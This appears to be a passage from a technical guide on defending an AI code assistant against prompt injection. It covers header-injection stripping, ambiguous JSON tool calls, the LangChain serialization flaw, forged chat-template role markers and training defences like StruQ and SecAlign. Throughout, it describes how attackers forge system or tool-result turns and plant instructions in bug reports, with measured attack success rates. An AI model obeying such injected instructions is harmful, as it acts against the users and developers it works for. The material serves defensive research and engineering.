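Before: 0D 0D 0A 0A
After:  0D 0A
```

The code removes the middle pair, and the outer two bytes then form a new pair. Repeating the deletion until nothing changes would solve this. It is simpler to delete every 0D and every 0A individually, as the fix suggested for Nodemailer in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vvjj-xcjg-gr5g* (2026) does, because removing single characters can't create new ones.

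Deleting line breaks joins the text on either side. If a check for a forbidden word runs before the deletion, an attacker can put a line break in the middle of the word, and the deletion will put the word back together after the check. Any check must therefore come after the last change to the text. Deletion can also merge two email addresses on separate lines into one unintended address.

Replacing each forbidden character with a space keeps the text on either side of it apart. The general HTTP standard, which mda2av's *NUL-IN-HEADER-VALUE* quotes, allows receivers to do this or reject the message. HTTP/3 requires rejection, but Mozilla's *Bug 1818483* points out that Firefox's code inserted spaces instead. An agent's tools should usually reject forbidden characters too, because the model can then read the error and try again with a corrected value. If a tool silently changes the value,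 the model may get the result of a request it never made.

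## Giving a structured tool call only one reading

Once the server has found the end of a message, it has to read the tool call inside. A call can be valid JSON without matching the tool's schema, and it can match the schema without being safe to use. Three sets of arguments for `search_code` show the difference:

| Arguments | Valid JSON | Matches the schema | Safe to search for |
|---|---|---|---|
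| `{"pattern": "parse_date", "folder": "src"` | No, the closing brace is missing | No | No |
| `{"pattern": "parse_date", "folder": "src", "context": "2"}` | Yes | No, `context` should be a number | Depends on the handler |
| `{"pattern": "-v", "folder": "src"}` | Yes | Yes | Only if the handler puts `--` before the pattern |

### What constrained generation guarantees

To generate each token of a tool call, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. In constrained generation, this software first determines which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema requires a whole number for `context`, the next token after the colon can be a digit but not a quotation mark.

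Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this grammar-constrained sampling, and developers turn it on by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. Without it, a model might send the text `"2"` instead of the number 2 or leave out a required field, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* explains that the company's older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also makes the model follow the schema.

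The guarantee has exceptions. OpenAI warns that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. OpenAI and Anthropic also support only part of JSON Schema, the language developers use to write these definitions. For structured responses, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the Java library rejects unsupported constraints, while the Python and TypeScript libraries transform the schema before sending it and validate the response afterwards.

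Constrained generation covers only what the model writes. Another client may call the MCP server directly, and a gateway may change the call before it reaches the server. The server should therefore validate every call against its own full schema, even if the model's provider has already enforced one.

Constraining the structure of a tool call does not make the strings in it safe. The grammar for a JSON string allows every character in some form, so a string with a semicolon is as valid as one without. OpenAI advertises that developers no longer need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses, but that covers only the format, not what a shell or database will do with the value.

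### Tightening the schema

A schema can still reduce the number of values that reach the handler. This one adds a `language` argument to the search tool, which the handler can turn into a filter on file names:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "pattern":     {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 500},
   "folder":      {"type": "string", "maxLength": 100,
                   "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9_][A-Za-z0-9_./-]*$"},
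   "language":    {"enum": ["any", "python", "javascript"]},
   "context":     {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 10},
   "ignore_case": {"type": "boolean"}},
 "required": ["pattern", "folder"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Fixed choices, written with `enum`, are the strongest of these limits because the developer writes every permitted value. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) used them for a database tool whose sort order could only be `asc` or `desc`. The handler should still look the word up instead of pasting it into a command, as with the sort orders in the bug database.

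The regular expression for `folder` excludes spaces, quotes and a leading hyphen. It needs `^` and `$` because JSON Schema otherwise accepts a value if any part of it matches. In Python's regular expressions, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a Python validator may accept a folder name that a JavaScript validator rejects.

The expression also accepts two dots between slashes, which can lead out of the project, so the handler must still resolve the path and check that it stays inside. The expression rejects `.github`, a folder that a developer might want to search. The search pattern has only a length limit, since source code can contain any character.

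The last line bans undeclared fields, which JSON Schema allows by default. Extra fields are harmless if the handler ignores them, but many handlers pass the whole argument object to a library, which lets the model set any option the library recognises, such as Nodemailer's message size.

Bray's *The I-JSON Message Format* (2015), which defines a stricter form of JSON for internet protocols, instead recommends that receivers ignore fields they don't recognise, so that a protocol can gain new fields without breaking old software. This is reasonable for the outer MCP message, which may come from a newer client. An error is more useful for tool arguments, because an unknown field usually means the model has called the tool incorrectly, and the error lets it correct the call.

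### Where JSON allows several readings

Validation assumes that the validator and the handler see the same values. JSON does not guarantee this. The following call names two folders:

```json
{"pattern": "parse_date", "folder": "src", "folder": "tests"}
```

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) states that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. If a name occurs twice, the receiver's behaviour is unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last value, others report an error, and some return both. Suppose a tool call gives the folder twice, first as `src` and then as `tests`. If the permission check uses the first value and the search server uses the last, the check approves a search of `src` but the server searches `tests`.

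Douglas Crockford, who wrote the first version of this standard, said in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) that in a perfect world "SHOULD" would become "MUST", but that this was no longer possible. He suggested that parsers should reject repeated names or, failing that, always take the last one. The 2017 standard didn't adopt this. A parallel standard, ECMA-404, neither requires nor recommends unique names, as alexwlchan points out in *Duplicate names in JSON*.

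Repeated names can also look different. JSON lets a sender write any character as an escape sequence, so `"folder"` and `"\u0066older"` are the same name. A filter that searches the raw text for repeated names would miss this pair. I-JSON bans repeated names, including those that match only after the escapes are decoded.

Numbers are ambiguous too, because the standard lets each parser limit their range and precision. Suppose the assistant can close a bug report with a tool called `close_report(id)`, and the report's number is 9007199254740993. JavaScript stores ordinary numbers as double-precision values, which have 53 significant binary digits. Up to 2⁵³, which is 9007199254740992, that is enough for every whole number. From there to 2⁵⁴ it is enough only for the even ones:

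```
Sent:                    9007199254740993   (2^53 + 1)
Nearest doubles:         9007199254740992   and   9007199254740994
After rounding:          9007199254740992
```

JavaScript reads JSON numbers as doubles, and 9007199254740993 lies exactly halfway between two of them. The rounding rule picks the one whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is the lower one, 9007199254740992. Python's JSON library keeps whole numbers exactly. A permission check in Python would therefore approve closing report 9007199254740993, and a JavaScript server would close report 9007199254740992 instead.

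Receivers can be expected to agree on integers up to 9007199254740991. A double can also hold 9007199254740992 exactly, but 9007199254740993 rounds to the same value, so a receiver can't determine which one was sent. I-JSON recommends sending larger integers as strings, so the schema for `close_report` should require a string of digits, and the server should convert it to a type that can hold the number exactly.

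Bray's 2017 standard leaves other choices to parsers. They may accept text that isn't JSON, and Python's library accepts `NaN` as a number by default. Parsers may also limit the size and depth of a message. A string can contain half of a two-part Unicode character, and different programs may then report different lengths for it or even crash.

### Parsing once

The safest response to an ambiguous call is to reject it. The JSON standards allow this: according to TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a program may restrict which valid JSON texts it will process. Python's library has a hook for each of the main problems:

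```python
def unique(pairs):
    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("an object repeats a name")
    return dict(pairs)

def exact_integer(digits):
    number = int(digits)
    if abs(number) > 2**53 - 1:
        raise ValueError("send large integers as strings")
    return number

def refuse(word):
    raise ValueError(word + " is not valid JSON")

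def parse_strictly(text):
    return json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=unique,
                      parse_int=exact_integer, parse_constant=refuse)
```

The library calls `unique` for every object, including nested ones, after decoding the escapes in the names. The code doesn't catch incomplete Unicode characters, but Python raises an error if the program later tries to write one as UTF-8.

The rest of the program should never return to the original text:

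1. Parse the text strictly.
2. Validate the result against the full schema.
3. Copy only the declared fields into a new object.
4. Give that object to the permission check, the log and the handler.

Step 3 protects the handler if someone later relaxes the schema, though it seems unnecessary while the schema bans undeclared fields. Nested objects need the same treatment.

In an MCP server, the SDK usually parses the message before the handler runs. If the parser keeps only the last value for a repeated name, the handler can't detect the earlier ones. The strict parser therefore has to process the message when it first arrives, and a builder who can't change the SDK's parser may need to run the strict one in a small program in front of the server.

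In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that deployed parsers often disagreed about tool calls. Only a single shared parse worked among the defences they compared.

The permission check and the handler can easily share a single parse when they are in the same program. If they are in separate programs, the checker should write a new message from the object it approved, because the next parser could interpret the original bytes differently. The new message has no repeated names or unusual escapes, which leaves little room for a different interpretation.

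Sometimes the server also needs proof that the checker approved this exact call. The checker can sign the call, but a signature covers bytes, and the same object can be written in many ways. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one way of writing each object:

```
Received:   { "pattern": "parse_date", "folder": "\u0073rc", "context": 3.0 }
Canonical:  {"context":3,"folder":"src","pattern":"parse_date"}
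```

The canonical form has no optional white space, puts the names in a fixed order and uses JavaScript's rules for writing numbers and strings, so both programs can produce it independently and get the same bytes. They need a library made for this purpose, because ordinary settings for sorted output are not enough. Python's library, for example, would still write `3.0` instead of `3`. The signed object should include the tool's name and an identifier for the call, so that nobody can reuse the approval for another call.

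Canonical form can't repair an ambiguous message. If a parser silently drops one of two folders, it produces a canonical version of whichever call remains. The two report numbers from the earlier example would both become 9007199254740992, so a signature for one would also be valid for the other. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require I-JSON as input and tell receivers to check that a message follows the I-JSON rules before verifying the signature. Their scheme was published as an informational document, not an official internet standard, so builders can't assume that other companies' software supports it.

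The main drawback of strict parsing is that it can break existing clients. Some may send repeated names or large integers without anyone having noticed, and their calls will start to fail. A builder replacing the parser in an older service should first log the calls that the new one would reject.

### JSON text inside a string

Some model APIs return a tool's arguments as a string that itself contains JSON. If the assistant searches for `say "hi"`, the call looks like this:

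```json
{"name": "search_code",
 "arguments": "{\"pattern\": \"say \\\"hi\\\"\", \"folder\": \"src\"}"}
```

The outer parser reads `arguments` as a single string. It removes one layer of backslashes and returns this text:

```json
{"pattern": "say \"hi\"", "folder": "src"}
```

At this stage nothing has checked the inner text for repeated names or large numbers, because the outer parser treated it as a string of characters. An outer schema that requires a string accepts any text, including text that isn't JSON. The program must call `parse_strictly` again on the inner text and validate the result against the tool's own schema. "Parse once" therefore means parsing each layer of encoding once and having every component use the result.

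Developers sometimes create the same problem themselves by declaring a structured argument as a string. For example, a tool might have a string argument called `filter` in which the model writes a JSON object. Constrained generation then can't enforce the object's structure, and a permission check that only covers the outer fields misses the filter's contents. It's better to declare `filter` as an object with its own fields. If the service behind the tool requires JSON text, the handler can produce it from the object after all the checks.

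The opposite mistake is to parse text that was never meant as JSON. Some libraries parse any string argument that looks like an object or a list. This is wrong for a code search, because `{"debug": true}` may be the exact text the developer wants to find. A library should parse a string argument as JSON only if the schema defines it as encoded JSON.

### Reserved names in stored objects

JSON can represent text, numbers and lists, but not the objects of a particular programming language. Libraries that save such objects as JSON often add a field with a reserved name. When the library loads data containing this field, it builds an object of a certain class instead of returning plain data. The reserved name works like a delimiter, and untrusted data that contains it needs escaping.

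LangChain, the framework behind the chatbots in the prompt-to-SQL tests, marks its own objects in saved data with an `lc` field. Its functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape ordinary data that contained the same field. When the application later loaded the saved data, LangChain treated the untrusted part as one of its own objects. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as fixed.

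The attack could begin with prompt injection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the most common route was through extra fields in a model's response, such as `response_metadata`. An attacker could influence these fields through text the model read, and some of LangChain's streaming functions then saved and reloaded them. By default, the loaded object could fetch secrets from environment variables, where many applications keep API keys. It could also create objects from LangChain's packages with settings the attacker chose. Developers had little reason to suspect the data because their own application had written it.

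The fix wraps any ordinary object that contains `lc` in another object whose only field is `__lc_escaped__`. On loading, LangChain removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. According to LangChain's *load* page, the same happens if an attacker supplies the wrapper. The fixed version also no longer reads secrets from the environment by default and creates only objects whose classes are on an allowlist. GCVE's *GHSA-r399-636x-v7f6* describes the same flaw in LangChain's JavaScript library, where the fix also limits nesting to 50 levels by default.

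OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) reports that a faulty check for secret markers let some untrusted objects through unescaped. Several older functions also loaded data with the widest possible list of allowed classes. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix the check, and LangChain is deprecating the older functions. GitLab notes that applications that first reduced each request to a fixed form, such as a plain string, were unlikely to be exposed.

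A list of permitted classes limits which objects an attacker can create but not the settings inside them. LangChain's documentation gives the example of a chat model whose `base_url` points to the attacker's server, which makes the application send its requests there. It calls even the current default list unsafe for untrusted data, and recommends not loading such data or, if that is unavoidable, allowing only chat messages.

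Chat messages are safer because creating one doesn't start any other code. But the later advisory warns that an attacker could use them to poison a saved conversation, and the affected classes include system messages, which usually carry the developer's instructions. An application should accept only text from outside sources and create the message itself, with a role its own code chooses.

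## Keeping forged role markers out of the model's input

An application that creates its own chat messages assigns a role to each piece of text. Before the model runs, software joins the messages into one sequence, where only the role markers show where each part came from. A bug report that contains the characters of a role marker can therefore add a forged marker to the sequence.

### From messages to tokens

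Once the code assistant has fetched the issue, the host holds the system instructions, the developer's request and a tool result containing the issue's text. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come with a chat template, a small program that joins these messages in order into a single string. The template puts a marker before each message to name its role and usually another after it to close it. A tokeniser then splits the string into tokens from the model's vocabulary and replaces each token with its number.

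Most tokens stand for fragments of ordinary text, but developers reserve some for structure. Role markers are usually reserved tokens. Each has a spelling so that the template can write it as text. The tokeniser replaces each of these spellings with its reserved token and splits the rest of the string into ordinary tokens. The string does not record which parts the template wrote, so the tokeniser also turns a marker from the issue into a reserved token.

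Here is an invented marker with invented token numbers:

```
Characters:                  @@turn@@
As one reserved token:       90001
As several ordinary tokens:  417 2208 417
```

In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, the twelve-character marker that opens a turn can become either one reserved token or six ordinary ones, according to *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). Both versions decode to the same characters, so a log that stores only text can't show which one the model received.

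If the markers in the issue become reserved tokens, the issue can close the tool result and open a system message that looks genuine to the model. An open-weight model's markers can't be kept secret, because its template is public. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the tokenisers of 256 popular chat models by putting marker spellings in a user's message. With default settings, all 256 produced a reserved token.

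### Encoding untrusted text separately

The remedy resembles a parameterised query, in which the database fixes the structure before it receives the value:

1. Copy the tokeniser and remove the table that maps marker spellings to reserved tokens.
2. Encode the text of each message with this copy.
3. Check that the result contains no reserved token.
4. Add the role markers as token numbers, not as text.

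A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def encode_chat(messages):
    ids = []
    for role, text in messages:
        body = plain.encode(text)
        if RESERVED & set(body):
            raise ValueError("reserved token in message text")
        ids += [OPEN[role]] + body + [CLOSE]
    return ids
```

`plain` is the copied tokeniser, which must not add a start-of-text marker, and `RESERVED` is the set of reserved token numbers. Real templates also include line breaks and tool descriptions, but the principle is the same. If E(t) is the set of tokens that the copy produces for a text t, and C is the set of reserved tokens, then E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t an attacker could write. This guarantee covers only the tokens, so the characters of a forged marker still reach the model and may mislead it.

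Encoding the pieces separately can change how the tokeniser splits text where two pieces meet. In tests on two models, Zhan and colleagues found that this added at most one token to a prompt without forged markers. Yang and colleagues avoid this difference by running the template with placeholders instead of messages, converting only the template's own markers, and encoding everything between two markers as one piece. On prompts without an attack, this gave exactly the standard token sequence for all five models they tested.

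Zhan and colleagues warn that skipping the table and calling the algorithm inside the tokeniser directly also skips the preparation of the text. The direct call drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for an emoji, but it works on the plain marker strings that a developer would probably test.

Removing the table isn't enough for Kimi-K2, another open-weight model, because five of its tool markers are in the ordinary part of the vocabulary. The encoder must also split the text without using those tokens. It always can, because the vocabulary contains a token for every byte.

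Separate encoding has little downside in normal use. It changed no tokens in 545 AgentDojo tool outputs without attacks. On 57 AgentDojo tasks, agents completed 69.0% with it and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, and the test was too small to detect a change of less than about 14 percentage points.

### What current tokenisers and servers do

Builders often rely on an existing setting instead of a separate encoder. The main ones behave as follows:

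| Software | Marker spelling in untrusted text | Relevant setting | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokenisers | Becomes a reserved token by default | `split_special_tokens=True` encodes it as ordinary text | Markers not declared special |
| tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser library | Causes an error by default | `disallowed_special=()` encodes it as ordinary text | Markers not declared special |
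| vLLM 0.11.0, a server for open-weight models | Becomes a reserved token, in user messages and tool results | The host can send token numbers instead of text | The host must encode the text safely itself |

The Hugging Face option has a gap because it affects only the added vocabulary tokens that the developer declares special in the files accompanying the model. Many developers declare role markers special but not the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

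Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, an attacker could still forge at least one tool or reasoning marker when the option was on. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have this gap, but Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss do not. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a different selection and test, finding that 56.6% of their 256 tokenisers were still open to forgery with the option on.

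For the code assistant, these markers matter most, because the issue arrives inside a tool result. An attacker could close that result early and add a second, false one. Zhan and colleagues tested a tool result forged this way on four models, and found that encoding its markers as ordinary text lowered attack success by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points. The forged tool result was a weaker attack than a forged system message on all four.

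A builder should therefore test the tokeniser instead of relying on the name of an option. They can put every marker spelling from the model's files into a tool result, send it through the same code as real traffic and inspect the token numbers. The test should include altered spellings, because some tokenisers accept those too. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variants with changes to case, spacing or Unicode form. Of these, 27.3% still produced a reserved token by default and 5.1% did so with the Hugging Face option.

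Tiktoken's default error is safe, but it lets anyone stop the assistant from reading an issue by putting a marker in it. Encoding the marker as ordinary text is more useful, especially for a code assistant, since a chat application's source code may legitimately contain markers.

Developers who use a hosted model usually send messages and leave the tokenising to the provider, so they can't inspect the tokens. They can still put untrusted text in a tool message instead of the system message.

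### How much a forged marker helps an attacker

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared ordinary prompt injections with the same instructions wrapped in the target model's chat template. The wrapped version presented an opening line as a system message and the attacker's request as a user message. The wrapping raised the average attack success rate over six open-weight models from 5.18% to 32.05% on three of AgentDojo's four settings, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent.

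The increase varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% against gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama 4 Maverick. The forged messages also made agents complete fewer of the users' tasks. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of them under the plain attack and 35.0% under the wrapped one.

A template from a related model can work too. Chang and colleagues did not know the templates of closed models, so they used those of open-weight ones. With the gpt-oss template, the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1%. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 8.2% to at most 10.3%.

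These experiments don't show whether the models responded to the reserved tokens or to text that looked like a template. The difference matters to developers because separate encoding removes only the tokens. Zhan and colleagues therefore compared prompts with identical characters, in which the forged markers were encoded as either reserved tokens or ordinary ones.

Encoding the markers as ordinary text also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself affect the model. As a control, they kept the reserved markers and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces, until the prompt had exactly the same number of tokens. They then measured the gap

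Δ = ASR(control) − ASR(ordinary markers),

where ASR is the attack success rate. They ran 400 InjecAgent cases for each combination of model and attacker's goal, three to five times each:

| Model | Attacker's goal | Control, reserved markers | Ordinary markers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 |
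| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 |

The control's success rate stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack's, so the extra tokens had little effect. Removing the reserved tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families.

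Qwen3-8B was the exception because it could recognise a forged turn from its text. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this reasoning off, the rate of harmful actions with ordinary markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap widened to about 50 points.

Deng and colleagues had earlier reported that turning the markers into ordinary text had no effect on the same model, Qwen3-8B. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the harmful call in cases where the attack already worked. When Zhan and colleagues repeated this measurement, the probability was above 99% in every such case and barely changed when the markers became ordinary text, even though the share of successful attacks fell sharply.

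The effect seems to come from training. A model represents each token as a vector, a learned list of numbers. During training as an assistant, the vectors of role markers appear only at real boundaries between messages, so the model can learn to treat them as the start of a new instruction. In all three pairs of models that Zhan and colleagues compared, the version trained to follow instructions favoured reserved markers more than its base version did.

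Other vectors can have the same effect. On Llama-3.1, an ordinary token with a similar vector fully restored the attack. Attackers who searched for such substitutes undid most of the benefit of separate encoding on three of the four models. The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in a different test. Their models answered questions about a text or classified it, and the attack succeeded if the model printed a chosen string. A forged user turn worked 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8% without them. Misspelled markers, which never become reserved tokens, worked 93.0% of the time. The models were easy to mislead even without forged markers, since an instruction with no marker worked about 62% of the time.

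The result changed when the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this instruction reduced the plain attack's success rate to 4.1%, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Separate encoding lowered that to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, another small open-weight model, it lowered the forged turn's success rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. Reserved tokens help an attacker most when the model would otherwise resist the instruction, which probably explains much of the disagreement with *Same Bytes*.

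In one case, with the basic system message, separate encoding raised the average success of a forged system message from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the attacker's text stayed inside the user's turn and the models followed it there. The encoding is still worth using because it removes a forgery that no prompt instruction can reliably stop, but half of the forged turns on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded even with both defences.

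### Deleting or escaping the markers

A filter that deletes marker spellings is easier to add than a second tokeniser, but it damages text that the model may need. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy text that contained markers, name the first marker, count the markers or replace them. The models got 59.9% of these tasks right with separate encoding and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers. They got 23.0% right when the filter substituted a placeholder and 24.1% when it substituted look-alike characters. A code assistant behind such a filter would have the same difficulty with a bug in a chat application's template.

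Deletion has one advantage over separate encoding, because it also removes the appearance of a boundary. A forged user turn succeeded 74.6% of the time after deletion and 92.8% with separate encoding. However, a filter can only delete markers it recognises. Chang and colleagues changed a tenth of the template's characters at random, and the attack still worked better than a plain injection on all three models they tested.

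Some applications rely on HTML escaping, though their developers often did not choose it for this purpose. Handlebars, a widely used template language for web pages, is also popular for building prompts. If the developer puts a variable in double braces, Handlebars rewrites angle brackets, quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs as HTML codes. With triple braces, it inserts the value unchanged. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether double braces also protect a prompt.

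They protect it only if the markers contain characters that HTML escaping rewrites. The results for GPT-4o mini show the difference, with success defined as the model abandoning its task and printing the attacker's word:

| Style of role marker | Effect of HTML escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, angle brackets | Rewrites every marker | 56% | 12% |
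| XML tags, angle brackets | Rewrites every marker | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML (an OpenAI format), angle brackets | Rewrites every marker | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2, angle and square brackets | Rewrites some markers | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings, hash signs | None | 88% | 88% |
| Role name followed by a colon | None | 100% | 100% |

The choice of model mattered more than the escaping. Across all marker styles, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the attacker's instructions in 97% of trials without escaping and 91% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Each figure in the table comes from only 16 scenarios, run three times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

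The markers reached these hosted models as ordinary text, so the study measured only the effect of text that looks like a role marker. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on servers that convert such text into reserved tokens.

Rashidi recommends leaving HTML escaping on because it adds no overhead and does no harm. This is reasonable for prose but not for source code, where `if a < b` would become `if a &lt; b`. The assistant might then search for the altered text and find nothing. Separate encoding leaves the code intact and covers every reserved token, whatever characters it contains.

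A separate encoder can't protect headings or role names followed by colons either, because these usually have no reserved tokens. Developers who have invented such a format for a chat model should switch to the model's own template.

### Training the model to respect the boundary

Reserved markers give the model a reliable boundary, but the model still has to ignore instructions on the wrong side of it. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, combined the markers with a filter and special training. In their system, the application supplies its instruction and the untrusted data separately. The software in front of the model does the following:

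1. It deletes every marker spelling from the data, and also any pair of hash signs, since an imitation marker made of hash signs had proved somewhat effective.
2. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, so that the remaining characters can't form a new marker.
3. It puts reserved markers around the instruction and the data.

Chen and colleagues then trained two models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on an existing set of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged and added an unrelated instruction to the data in a quarter. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction, as if a new turn had begun. They altered only examples that contained data. The correct answer always responded only to the original instruction.

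Before training, the strongest handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time on both models. After training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Imitation markers with a missing colon, different capitals or a spelling mistake also failed almost every time. Answer quality hardly changed. A judging model rated Llama's answers above a reference model's 67.6% of the time, up from 67.2% before training, while Mistral's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

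Automated attacks remained a problem. One method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's parameters to find a string of characters that produces the answer the attacker wants. Its success rate fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral. Each attack requires access to the parameters and about 256,000 queries, but anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.

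The reserved markers contributed less to these results than one might expect. Chen and colleagues also trained Llama with ordinary text markers and the same strict filter, and the best attack using real or slightly altered markers succeeded only 1% of the time. The reserved markers mainly improved the model's answers, which scored 67.6% with them and 66.0% with text markers.

The instruction hierarchy, by Wallace and colleagues (2024), extends this idea from two kinds of text to several. It trains a model to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. This training makes the role markers more important, because an attacker who forges a system marker can claim the highest priority for their text.

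Another successor to StruQ, *SecAlign* (2024), keeps the reserved markers and the filter but changes the training. For each input x with an injected instruction, the model gets a good answer, which follows the trusted instruction, and a bad answer, which follows the injected one. Training then minimises this loss:

```
−log σ( β·log[π(good|x) / π₀(good|x)] − β·log[π(bad|x) / π₀(bad|x)] )
```

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ's training used only the good answer. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which examines attacks on both defences, the reported attack success rates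 against SecAlign are close to 0% for handwritten attacks and for GCG.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign made larger models much less useful, a serious drawback for agents. SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an AgentDojo task, the user's own request came last, and the model returned an empty answer.

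Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the injected instructions to the beginning of the data. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples, so that the model doesn't also have to learn another model's style. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks before any defensive training, 15.5% after training with only the second change, and 84.5% after training with both.

Attack success on this model fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent. On WASP, a test of web navigation, completed attacks fell from 2.4% to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 62.2% to 59.5%. The attacks in these tests were not adapted to the defence.

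Other developers change the model so that it represents instructions and data differently. Yang and colleagues found that separate encoding gave models trained this way no further protection. But the training had lowered accuracy on harmless input by 11.4 points, and separate encoding does not cause this loss.

Meta-SecAlign still requires safe encoding, because its design depends on untrusted text staying inside its own message. If a server turns a marker in the bug report into a reserved token, the model receives the stranger's text as a message from the user, whose instructions it is trained to follow.

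## Marking and cleaning untrusted text that the model must read

Even if forged role markers reach the model only as ordinary text, it still has to read the bug report and may follow an instruction written there in plain sentences. Many developers therefore change the text before the model receives it. They can mark it so that the model recognises it as untrusted, or clean it so that less of it reaches the model.

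### Four ways to mark a sentence

Suppose the bug report contains the sentence "To reproduce, delete the cache." The reporter meant it for a human programmer, but an overeager assistant might delete the cache itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call this an accidental injection. Their method, Spotlighting, transforms untrusted text and explains the transformation to the model in the system message. Here is the sentence with four kinds of marking, roughly from weakest to strongest:

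```
Fixed marks:         <<To reproduce, delete the cache.>>
Random delimiters:   [f7x9k2]To reproduce, delete the cache.[/f7x9k2]
Mark between words:  To^reproduce,^delete^the^cache.
Full encoding:       VG8gcmVwcm9kdWNlLCBkZWxldGUgdGhlIGNhY2hlLg==
```

Fixed marks can be placed around untrusted text, with a system message telling the model never to obey anything between them. Anyone who learns the marks can put the closing one in a bug report, so that the text after it seems to be outside the untrusted section. Willison's *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* called this approach ineffective when OpenAI's training material suggested it in 2023. Hines and colleagues also advise against it and include it only for comparison.

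Random delimiters make it harder for an attacker to forge the closing mark. The host generates a new string for each request, so someone who wrote a bug report last week can't know it. If the string has k characters, each chosen at random from a set of N, a single guess is right with probability 1/Nᵏ, which is about one in 2.2 billion for six lowercase letters or digits. The host must not reuse the string, because the model might repeat it in an answer that the attacker can read. Even with a new string each time, a model may accept a closing mark that is only similar to the real one.

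Datamarking, as Hines and colleagues call it, puts a mark between all words to show the origin of each one, even in the middle of a long report. An attacker can avoid the marks by writing without spaces. Inserting a random mark at random positions between tokens counters this. Hines and colleagues suggest starting with a character that Unicode reserves for private use, since software can delete it from the incoming text without losing anything.

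This method suits prose better than source code. If the marks replace spaces, tabs and line breaks alike, the model can't tell how a line of Python was indented. It may also copy a marked line into `pattern` and search for text that doesn't occur in any file.

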